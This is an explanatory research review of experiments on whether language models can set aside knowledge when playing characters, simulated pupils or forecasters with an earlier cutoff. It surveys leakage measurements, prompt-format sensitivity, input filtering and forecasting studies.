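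### What remains of the "irreducible" entanglement

If "irreducible" means only that a role prompt leaves the model's knowledge in place, the claim is true, but it is equally true of an actor who reads a script. The claim would be more interesting if it meant that the knowledge always affects the performance. Camerer and colleagues' w is useful here because it treats influence as a matter of degree. In their experiment, w fell by about half under market conditions, so the influence is not fixed even in people. Zhang found that five of six proprietary models rarely used information that their characters could not perceive, although it was in the input and the models could understand it. This shows that a model can have information available and mostly keep it out of a character's replies, but it does not settle whether the same is true of knowledge in the weights.

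"Irreducible" could also mean that nobody can ever remove the knowledge. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model by training it further, going back to a copy saved before the relevant training, or training a new model on text that leaves the material out. These methods may work badly or cost too much, but none of them can be used to make a human teacher forget subtraction.

People may still have an important practical advantage over models in feigning ignorance. Training a model to be helpful and accurate makes it worse at playing a confused child, and human experts seem better at sensing what would reveal that they are pretending. Participants in the violin study shifted some probability towards the wrong container, whereas many of the open-weight models in Zhang's study repeated the secret. But the tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly. A proper test would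 give experienced teachers and models the same pupil profile and lesson, and count how often each used knowledge the pupil lacks.

### Whether a model knows anything to begin with

So far, "knowing" has meant only that a model gives the right answers when asked. Some philosophers would object to the word, and their views lead to different accounts of unknowing. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences of words. If that is right, the model has nothing to unknow, and leakage is just text that does not suit the character.

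Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, later explained that he was asking when words like "belief" are appropriate, and had not meant to dismiss such systems as mere prediction. He distinguished the bare model, a function from text to probabilities, from the larger system built around it, such as a chatbot. A role prompt changes how the chatbot behaves without changing the function. One could reasonably say that a chatbot set up as Raphael does not know how to borrow, even though the model inside it does.

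*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, goes further and holds that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters. On this view, the helpful assistant who borrows correctly and the pupil who cannot are both characters. Unknowing then means producing text that consistently fits someone who lacks the knowledge, since nobody is hiding expertise when the model plays the pupil.

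This view also explains why a vague role prompt is not enough. The paper describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, a prompt for "a third-grader who is weak at maths" does not select a particular misconception. Regenerating the first reply might produce a child who never borrows, or one who borrows and forgets to reduce the next digit. The paper notes that the chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, which is much like keeping a separate record of a pupil's state.

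There is good reason to doubt that the assistant and the pupil are on an equal footing. A model must be able to subtract to play someone who can, at least if the performance has to hold up on thousands of new problems, but it doesn't have to be unable to subtract to play someone who can't. Shanahan comes close to accepting that playing a competent character requires competence in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which says that little distinguishes role-play from authenticity when a model answers factual questions. A character's competence is therefore evidence about the model, but its incompetence may reflect only what the prompt asked for.

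Another approach identifies belief with a tendency to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The paper argues that AI agents built on language models can have beliefs according to almost all the theories it considers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it is useful to describe models as having beliefs. It tested whether an underlying set of beliefs could predict a model's various outputs, and found that this worked well for highly capable models but not necessarily for early ones. It leaves open whether these are beliefs in a deeper sense.

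On a dispositional view, role-play usually hides knowledge without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone took it out and dropped it. Similarly, a model playing Raphael still knows how to borrow if it would borrow once the role ended. To unknow something, a model would have to lose the tendency to use it across a wide range of prompts, which is close to the "unrecoverable" sense in the table.

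Philosophers who think that belief requires an internal representation would also look inside the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites research showing that models represent truth as roughly a single direction among their internal values, which lets researchers build "truth probes" that estimate whether a model treats a statement as true. The paper relates this to the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between merely playing a role and having "realized" it. If a probe marked "182 − 125 = 63" as false while the model was writing it, that would suggest the model was only playing the pupil, but it would not show that the correct answer had affected anything else the pupil did.

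Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how affects what a developer should aim for. A model that lacks a fact, such as an election result, can say so, but a pupil who lacks a skill, such as borrowing, still has to write something. Raphael writes 63 because he has learned a different procedure and applies it reliably. If developers only removed borrowing from a model, it might leave the answer blank or produce random digits. To get 63, and then 56 on the baker's rolls, it would also have to know how to follow Raphael's procedure.

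## Experiments with hidden information in the model's input

Leakage is easiest to measure when the hidden knowledge is in the model's input, because a researcher can replace one sentence there and leave everything else alone. Zhang did this in October 2026 with characters like those in games and simulations. The software behind such characters usually keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each person speaks. It passes the record to a language model, which speaks as one character at a time and so receives more information than that character has.

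### Twin scenes and net use

Each of Zhang's 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in one hidden fact. In one pair, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in a coastal town. Alex says that the glove is in the church in one version and that the broom is in the stairwell in the other. The record marks Alex's words as inaudible to Mira in both versions. A companion then asks Mira what she has found out about the item and its location.

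Playing Mira, the small model Qwen3.5-9B answered the first version with "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and in the twin it said the broom was in the stairwell. But when Zhang asked it, outside the role, whether Mira had heard Alex, it correctly answered no.

Zhang scores each reply as

D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, and I(foil) is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin. Otherwise each is 0. The average of D, in percentage points, is the net use. Both of Mira's replies score 1, so net use for this pair is 100 points. If the model had simply guessed "the church" both times, the first reply would have scored 1 and the second −1, for an average of zero. A character who admits to having heard nothing also scores zero.

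A model could get a perfect score by making every character claim ignorance. Zhang therefore also ran control scenes in which the character can hear or understand the same words, and measured how often the reply used them, a rate called permitted use. A good model should combine high permitted use with low net use. A program scored the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms, and it agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies.

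### Leakage in open-weight models

In Zhang's first study, a character from a role-playing game is present when someone says where an object is. The speaker uses either a language the character doesn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or English that the character can't hear. Zhang tested 11 models with publicly downloadable weights and at most 40 billion parameters each. Net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech it could not hear. No model scored below 45 in either condition. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, the target words appeared in 0.3 percent of replies.

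Net use of the secret stayed above 50 points even when the companion didn't ask for it. It was highest, at 81.7 points, when the companion asked what had been said. It was 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the question was what to do next.

Most of this leakage occurs even though the models read the record correctly. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, 10 of the 11 models were right in at least 87 percent of scenes. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall figure. Two other models often misread the flag for unheard speech, which explains part of their leakage in that condition. Some replies contradict themselves, as when a character mentions an envelope,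 complains of not understanding a word, and then adds something about the parking lot.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar gap using multiple-choice questions about short stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character believed or knew 99.4 percent of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The model systematically picked the wrong action, presumably because that action would make sense for someone who knew the whole story. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2 percent. The model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models, but it shows that a model can correctly describe the limits of a character's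 knowledge and still fail to apply them.

Net use also fell when the record stated the boundary more plainly. The figure of 66.7 points comes from scenes that only list the languages the character speaks, so the model has to infer that the character doesn't understand a Spanish sentence. A flag saying that the character did not understand the speech lowered net use by 21.6 points, and a full sentence saying that the character does not speak the language lowered it by 32.7. Even with that full sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 models.

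Larger models did not generally do better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter model, possibly because the smallest models make less use of anything in their input, including what they should ignore.

### Hidden actions, private messages and where characters search

The second study used shorter scenes, invented characters and two more kinds of barrier. Net use was 74.7 points for speech the character could not hear, 35.6 for speech in an unknown language, 60.6 for actions out of sight and 72.0 for other people's private messages. A model's performance may vary by barrier. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, almost never used speech its character could not understand, but it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most of its replies.

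The leaks also persisted when Zhang had four of the models continue the conversation through four neutral exchanges before the companion asked about the hidden fact. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points, and it had risen by about 16 points for speech in an unknown language.

Zhang used the same four models to test where characters search. The hidden fact influenced their choices most when the character could not hear the speech and least when it could not see an action. Such effects matter in simulations where researchers care more about what agents do than what they say.

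### Models that kept the boundary

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, available only through a company's service, and one much larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The companion always asked what had been said, the question that had produced the most leakage in the smaller models.

| Model | Net use, speech not understood | Net use, speech not heard | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
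| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. They could translate the foreign sentences, and their characters passed on almost everything they were allowed to know, so the low scores don't come from failing to understand the sentences or from a general reluctance to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, and it leaked more, at 35.8 points, when a flag explicitly marked the character as not having understood.

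Size does not explain the low scores, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as the small models. Zhang concludes that models can learn to keep the boundary, though the experiment can't show what in their training made the difference.

Net use, however, counts only replies that name the hidden object or place, so it can miss subtler influence. To look for this, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser, usually the same model, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but the guesser chose correctly 79 percent of the time with Llama 4 and 78 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old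 man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

When instructed more strongly to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote stories so far from the secret that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off too fast. The secret still affected the stories, and a simulated pupil that works out the right answer in order to avoid it has the same problem.

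The effect depends on how much freedom the task allows. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because some models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Zhang's characters gave brief answers to specific questions, which leave less room for a theme to develop than a story does. A net use near zero shows only that a character didn't name the fact. Zhang ran the search test on four open-weight models and none of the proprietary ones, so we don't know whether the hidden facts affected the choices of characters played by the proprietary models.

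### The same boundary in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in Zhang's first study but at most 4 points in part of the second, although the barrier was the same. To find out why, Zhang started with the second study's prompts, where Gemma did not leak on the question about content, and swapped in features of the first study's prompts one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene's record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. The same change raised it from 0 to 96 points on 96 new scenes.

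Different features mattered for other models. The character sheet raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68 points, even though a description of someone's background has no bearing on whether they heard a remark. For Falcon-H1-34B and Seed-OSS-36B, the wording of the question alone brought net use to 100.

Zhang then changed four features together: the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout and the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point. Changing only the layout or only the character sheet had no effect on Gemini, so testing one variation at a time could have missed the problem. Some strong models therefore comply less reliably when the prompt changes, while others appear robust, at least across the formats Zhang tried.

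Models are also sensitive to format outside role-play. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites earlier work in which trivial changes to spacing, separators and capitalisation shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Eliav gave five models the same content as formatted lists, plain text, prose and tables, and no format was best for all of them. Moving a block of 160 rules from the developer's instructions to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

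Eliav also found that when models were given 80 or more rules at once, none produced a reply that satisfied all of them. These were mostly mechanical rules about word counts and required phrases, so the exact number may not carry over to a pupil's gaps and misconceptions. But a developer who turns a detailed declaration into a hundred separate instructions shouldn't assume that the model will follow every one.

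A test result for a declared knowledge boundary applies only to the exact prompt that produced it. Two developers could test the same boundary on the same model and get opposite results because their software arranges the scene differently. Zhang recommends testing several formats and reporting permitted use alongside net use.

### Writing as the author, and reasoning first

Zhang suggests that models leak because of the fiction in their training text. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice, so a model has had much more practice at continuing a scene with full knowledge than with limited knowledge. If this is right, telling a model to write the character's line as the scene's author should produce about as much leakage as telling it to be the character. The two instructions did produce similar leakage, with net use of 76 and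 81 points for the author instruction and 82 and 87 for the character instruction. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because Zhang did not examine what happened inside the models.

The same slip occurs in longer stories. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives examples from a test in which a model narrates well-known films according to a plan. In *Toy Story*, none of the toys was supposed to know about Buzz Lightyear yet, but the model wrote that no sight or sound revealed his presence, which was true but gave away his name. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the model used Indiana Jones's line about snakes before the scene that was meant to reveal his phobia. The line is famous, so it may have come from the model's weights as much as from the plan.

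Zhang tested whether seven open-weight models leak less when they reason before answering. Leakage barely changed for speech in an unknown language and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Nearly all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 to 18 points. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with speech in an unknown language, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but the character still said where the wallet was.

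Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved much more. At high reasoning effort, its net use for speech in an unknown language fell from 26 points to 3, and its permitted use was 100 percent. Zhang varied the effort on no other proprietary model, so it is unclear how general the benefit is. Still, the result shows that a low-effort test can make a capable model look much leakier than it is at high effort.

### Filtering what the model receives

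The remedies Zhang compared differ mainly in who decides what the character can perceive. The *list-first prompt* leaves this to the model, which lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from the list. In the first study, this prompt reduced net use by 64.7 percent on average and barely affected permitted use. But it works only if the list leaves out the hidden information. Four models wrote such lists and then leaked almost nothing in their answers. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91 percent of its lists for speech in a language the character didn't know.

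With *self-filtering*, the model writes its own filtered version of the scene. With a *character view*, the software filters the scene using the access flags it already has. It keeps every event the character can perceive and replaces the others with what the character can still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." A cruder option deletes inaccessible events altogether. The table gives net use in points, followed by permitted use in percent, for six open-weight models.

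| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| Whole scene plus a written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Self-filtering | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
| Event deleted | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
| Character view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

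Self-filtering stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it had a serious drawback, because the models also removed things the character was allowed to know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who spoke Japanese.

Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view reduced mean net use from 60.7 points to zero, as expected, because a model can't repeat a random fact it never received. The more useful finding is that permitted use did not fall. The view also works better than deletion when a character should know that something happened but not the details. In a related test on four models, which the table doesn't show, characters mentioned the observable part of an event, such as Alex putting something away, in every reply with the view but in only 32 percent of replies after deletion.

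The character view depends on correct access flags. A game usually has them because its designers built the world, but a novel does not. The system in *Staying In Character* labels each fact in a novel with the characters who could know it. A language model drafts the labels and the researchers check them. On questions that a character should decline, the full system declined 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when it had the same facts but ignored the labels. A standard system that searched the book for relevant passages declined 10 percent of the time.

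Wrong labels can be worse than none. The system's overall score, which combines declining with answering correctly, was 73.3 with correct labels and 52.6 with no visibility limit, but it fell to 41.6 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Even with correct labels, the system failed to decline nearly a fifth of the time. Most of the novels are classics, so the model may have known some answers from training, and filtering the input doesn't remove knowledge stored in the weights.

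Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, argue for the opposite approach, leaving the hidden event in the input and stating that the character doesn't know about it. They prompt the model to work out what a character does and doesn't know before it answers a question about the character's beliefs. With this method, GPT-3.5 answered 86.0 percent of one set of false-belief questions correctly, compared with 70.4 percent when it first deleted the events the character missed. For GPT-4o, the figures were 96.5 and 91.5 percent.

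This is consistent with Zhang's result, because Jeon and Lee compared their method with ones in which the model itself deleted events and sometimes removed the wrong one. Their tests also used older models and questions with a fixed answer. In open conversation, spelling out what a character doesn't know could backfire, as the sentence about Buzz Lightyear did. Leaving the fact out is safer when the software has reliable access flags, but otherwise explicitly stating the character's ignorance may be better than trusting a model to edit the scene.

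### Why studies should report who had access to what

Giving a model access to hidden information can change a study's results even when the study isn't testing for leakage. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) simulated conversations in three ways. In the first, a single model knew both characters' goals and wrote the whole dialogue. In the second, a separate agent played each character and saw only that character's goals. In the third, separate agents played the characters but saw both characters' goals. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10. When GPT-3.5 generated the conversations, the single model scored 8.44, the agents that saw only their own goals scored 6.95, and the agents that saw both sets of goals scored 7.45.

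When two strangers at a party tried to find a mutual friend, the friend's name first came up, on average, 13 percent of the way through the single author's dialogues and 39 percent of the way through dialogues between separately informed agents. When the characters haggled over a price, they reached a deal 94 percent of the time with the single author and 30 percent of the time with separate agents. Agents who could see each other's goals still scored well below the single author at haggling, so knowing those goals doesn't fully explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that the single author also tended to make both characters too agreeable.

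Human judges thought the single author's dialogues sounded more natural, so readers would be unlikely to notice anything wrong with them. The problem can also spread through training data. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on such dialogues, separately informed agents reached a deal 93 percent of the time. They had picked up the agreeable style without the knowledge that produced it. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and these gaps may well differ in size today, but anyone who builds a simulation still has to choose between one author and several agents.

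Zhou and colleagues had to read the source code of a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town to find out which method it used, because the paper didn't mention it. They proposed a "simulation card" on which researchers would state, among other things, whether agents had different information. The card overlaps with part of the declaration that Yuan and colleagues later proposed for simulated students.

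*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which the agent really lacks information and has to ask for it. Its test environment, Incognita, keeps 18 customer-service tasks and the standard for success the same but varies how the agent reaches the facts and tools it needs. The agent either has all the shop's tools itself, works through one assistant who has them, or deals with six specialists without being told who can do what. Across four OpenAI models, average success was 83 percent with direct access, 74 percent through the single assistant and 45 percent with the six specialists.

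The size of the drop varied widely between models. Going from one assistant to six specialists, GPT-5.2's score fell by 63 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 30. The scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell by only 11 points each, which could be chance with so few tasks. From the direct-access scores, Hsu and Lu could not reliably tell any two of the four models apart. From the scores with specialists, they could distinguish five of the six possible pairs, although they decided to make this comparison only after seeing the data.

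Hsu and Lu can't tell which part of the change caused the drop, because the specialist condition changed several things at once. It divided up the information, added participants, hid who was responsible for what, and had specialists turn away misdirected questions without suggesting anyone else. Language models played the specialists, so some failures may have come from their wrong answers rather than the agent's poor questions. If a report said only that the agent had "limited access", readers couldn't tell these conditions apart.

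## Experiments that tell a model to ignore what it learned in training

Filtering the input stopped the leaks in Zhang's experiments, but it can't remove knowledge stored in a model's weights. The easiest alternative is to tell the model to answer as if it had never learned that knowledge.

In *Deduction under Perturbed Evidence* (2023), Sonkar and Baraniuk gave GPT-4 yes-or-no questions together with the facts needed to answer them, but changed a word or two so that the facts supported the opposite answer. For instance, a model told that heavier objects fall faster should conclude that a bowling ball falls faster than a ball bearing, as a student with that misconception would. GPT-4 got 91.9 percent of the original questions right but only 46.7 percent of the altered ones. When the prompt presented the facts as a student's responses and asked for the student's answer, the score rose to 62.7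 percent. The role helped GPT-4 set its own knowledge aside, though far from completely. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and it may have mistaken some of the altered facts for typing errors.

### Forecasts of events the model has read about

Forecasting questions allow a more direct test, because the date of an event shows whether a model could have learned the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* to compare simulated ignorance with true ignorance. A model is in simulated ignorance when a prompt tells it to act as if it did not know something it knows, and in true ignorance when its training never included the information.

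Li and colleagues gave nine models resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. One set had resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff of any of the models (the date at which a model's training data ends), so all of them had probably seen the answers. The other set had resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so none of them should have seen the answers. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the models could obey, they should forecast both sets about equally well.

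The paper reports 477 questions in one place and 470 in another. Its breakdown by model lists 201 earlier and 276 later questions, which add up to 477, so that figure appears to be correct.

Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

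Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap and left 52 percent. The remaining difference was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length before answering, or about 0.07 across all nine. (A diagram introducing the paper gives other scores, by which the instruction would have closed only 13 percent of the gap, but these don't fit the detailed results.)

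The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorise heavily reported events, such as elections, more deeply. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The two conditions use different questions, and the later ones may be harder to forecast. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. It should do somewhat worse on the later questions even without any leakage, so requiring a gap of zero is too strict.

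Li and colleagues answer this objection partly with human forecasts. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a gap of 0.011. The paper contrasts this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that figure seems to come from models that weren't given the cutoff instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was about 0.07, still several times the human one. The human forecasters also had current news for both sets of questions, so their similar scores don't show that the sets are equally hard for someone whose knowledge stops in January 2023.

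A better test uses questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not have included the outcomes, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. General ability probably can't either, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23, on questions whose answers were in neither model's training data.

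This is only one pair of models. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another, which matters for questions that resolved around then. By the paper's rule, questions from late 2024 should belong to neither of the two main sets. But one example of a "post-cutoff" question is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, and the model answering it has a listed cutoff of January 2025. If the later set includes other such questions, some models may have known the answers, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

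DeepSeek's advantage might come from recent background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes. A model trained on news up to December has more information about the state of a negotiation or an election campaign than one whose data stops in September. Using either kind of knowledge would break the prompt's ban on everything after January 2023. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek did not follow the instruction, but weaker evidence that it remembered the outcomes.

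Recent background knowledge can greatly improve a model's forecasts, even when it cannot have memorised the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd's forecasts. These gaps are nearly as large as the ones Li and colleagues attribute to leakage. Zhang and Stadie proved that researchers cannot use scores alone to distinguish memory of outcomes from legitimate recent knowledge, and need an outside reference, such as a similar model with a different cutoff. After adjusting for a matched model, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores looked suspicious, though their tests could have missed small effects. In a separate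 comparison, they did find a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025.

They also showed that a faint memory can distort a test almost as much as a clear one. Suppose a model without leaked information would have given an event a 40 percent chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. In general, if b₀ is the score without leakage and w is the fraction of the distance the forecast moves, the score improves by

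b₀ · w(2 − w).

Even a moderate lean towards the outcome can make the model look like a much better forecaster than it is.

A better design keeps the question the same and changes only whether the model could know the answer. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) came close to this with economic forecasts. One prompt told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, gave the date as 15 May 2005, listed the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt had the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but gave the date as February 2030. A model that obeyed the limit should have no reason to answer the two prompts differently. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each prompt and repeated the comparison for 80 dates. None of the three open-weight models tested passed.

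They acknowledge that a failure could have other causes. A model might treat the stated date as the real limit on its knowledge, or respond oddly to a year that it associates with science fiction. As a partial check, they moved the limit close to the models' release dates and varied the future date. In most cases, this changed the forecasts much less than switching between a real and a fake date had. The result therefore probably reflects a failure to ignore later knowledge, at least in these models, which did not reason before answering.

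Researchers can also check whether a model learned anything in training that it would need to ignore. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a prompt that contains only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. If the model confidently predicts the direction of the outcome with no news to go on, it has probably memorised the outcome or responds as if it had.

### Direct questions and questions about consequences

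*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) looks at individual answers instead of average scores. The researchers gave models an artificial cutoff date and asked three kinds of question. Factual questions ask about something that later changed, such as who the US president was in 2022. Semantic questions ask what a word meant at the time, such as "TikTok" in 2010, when it could only have suggested the sound of a clock. Causal questions ask about something that a later event affected, without mentioning that event. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

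The prompts told the models that their memory ended on a certain date and that they must assume they had never learned anything later, even if it seemed obvious. With three models that do not reason before answering, this worked on about 82.5 percent of factual questions and 70.0 percent of semantic ones, but only 19.2 percent of causal ones. A question about the president points directly to the knowledge that the model must ignore, but for the Olympics question, the model must first detect that its usual answer depends on the pandemic.

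Reasoning models did much better on the causal questions. The table gives success rates in percent under the two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Factual | Semantic | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 72.3 / 70.1 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9 / 88.7 | 56.8 / 61.7 | 47.8 / 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 / 76.4 | 57.8 / 57.1 | 15.2 / 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 / 86.5 | 74.6 / 69.3 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

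Both prompts also told the models to write only the answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 therefore had to answer immediately, while the reasoning models could first work out which later events were relevant. Some of the difference may disappear if ordinary models are allowed to write out their reasoning, though the researchers did not test this.

A model can pass this test without being ignorant of what happened after the cutoff. For factual and causal questions, the models chose between an answer that fitted their real knowledge and one that fitted the artificial cutoff, and they succeeded if the prompt made them switch to the second. A model could do this by recalling that the pandemic delayed the Games to 2021, then choosing 2020 because the pandemic came after 2018. It would give the right answer for someone in 2018 by using knowledge that person lacked. The semantic test is even more lenient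 because it counts any shift towards the older meaning as a success, even an incomplete one.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Both wordings set the same limit, so a model with a reliable sense of what people knew at the time should not respond to them so differently. A developer who writes "You are living in 2009" is probably using the less effective wording. The paper also found that putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after.

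*TEMPO* (2026), a study of methods for reducing leakage in forecasting tests, reports that models asked to rank stocks sometimes quoted closing prices from after the cutoff, even though the prompt clearly told them not to use later information. Leakage under this prompt was 5.4 percent in one model and 12.7 percent in the other. Letting models search for documents under a strict date filter often made leakage worse, because the search still returned later material closely related to the question.

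### Ratings of things the character has never heard of

Leakage is harder to see in simulated surveys because an opinion has no correct answer that could reveal the model's knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving each real item a made-up counterpart with a similar name. The real items were obscure food additives, supplements, skincare ingredients, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. For example, they paired the supplement psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". A character who has never heard of either should rate them about the same, so a consistent difference suggests that the model's knowledge of the real item affects the rating.

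Lee and colleagues stated in the prompt that the character had never heard of the item. They asked each of two models 96 times whether its character knew one of 24 real items, and no character claimed to. But in a separate experiment with five models, characters with the same instruction rated real items with a favourable record 0.324 points above their twins on a 7-point scale (95 percent interval 0.243 to 0.407). They rated 72 of the 88 favourable items above their twins. The effect is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the models played experts, but it appeared in all five models.

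A real item might get a higher rating because its name is familiar or because the model knows something good about it. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues also tested 90 items with unfavourable records. Familiarity should move the ratings of both groups in the same direction, while knowledge of the facts should move them in opposite directions. Let d₊ be the average difference between real items and their twins for favourable items, and d₋ the same difference for unfavourable ones. Then

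F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

where F is the part that the two groups share and S is the part that depends on whether the facts are good or bad. For household chemicals, where the characters rated how safe a product was to use around the home, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565. This gives

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425.

The characters rated chemicals with documented hazards as less safe than invented ones, although the prompt said they had heard of neither. Brands showed the opposite pattern, with an F of 0.568 and an S of −0.063. The characters said they were more likely to buy from real companies than from invented ones, even when the real company had a bad record.

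These effects can cancel out. Across all six categories, the unfavourable items differed from their twins by only 0.077 points, which could be mistaken for no leakage. The difference was −0.359 in the categories with direct questions about a hazard and +0.438 for brands and organisations. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the overall result, and the categories differ in more than their questions, so the type of question may not be the cause. A survey designer should still check each question separately.

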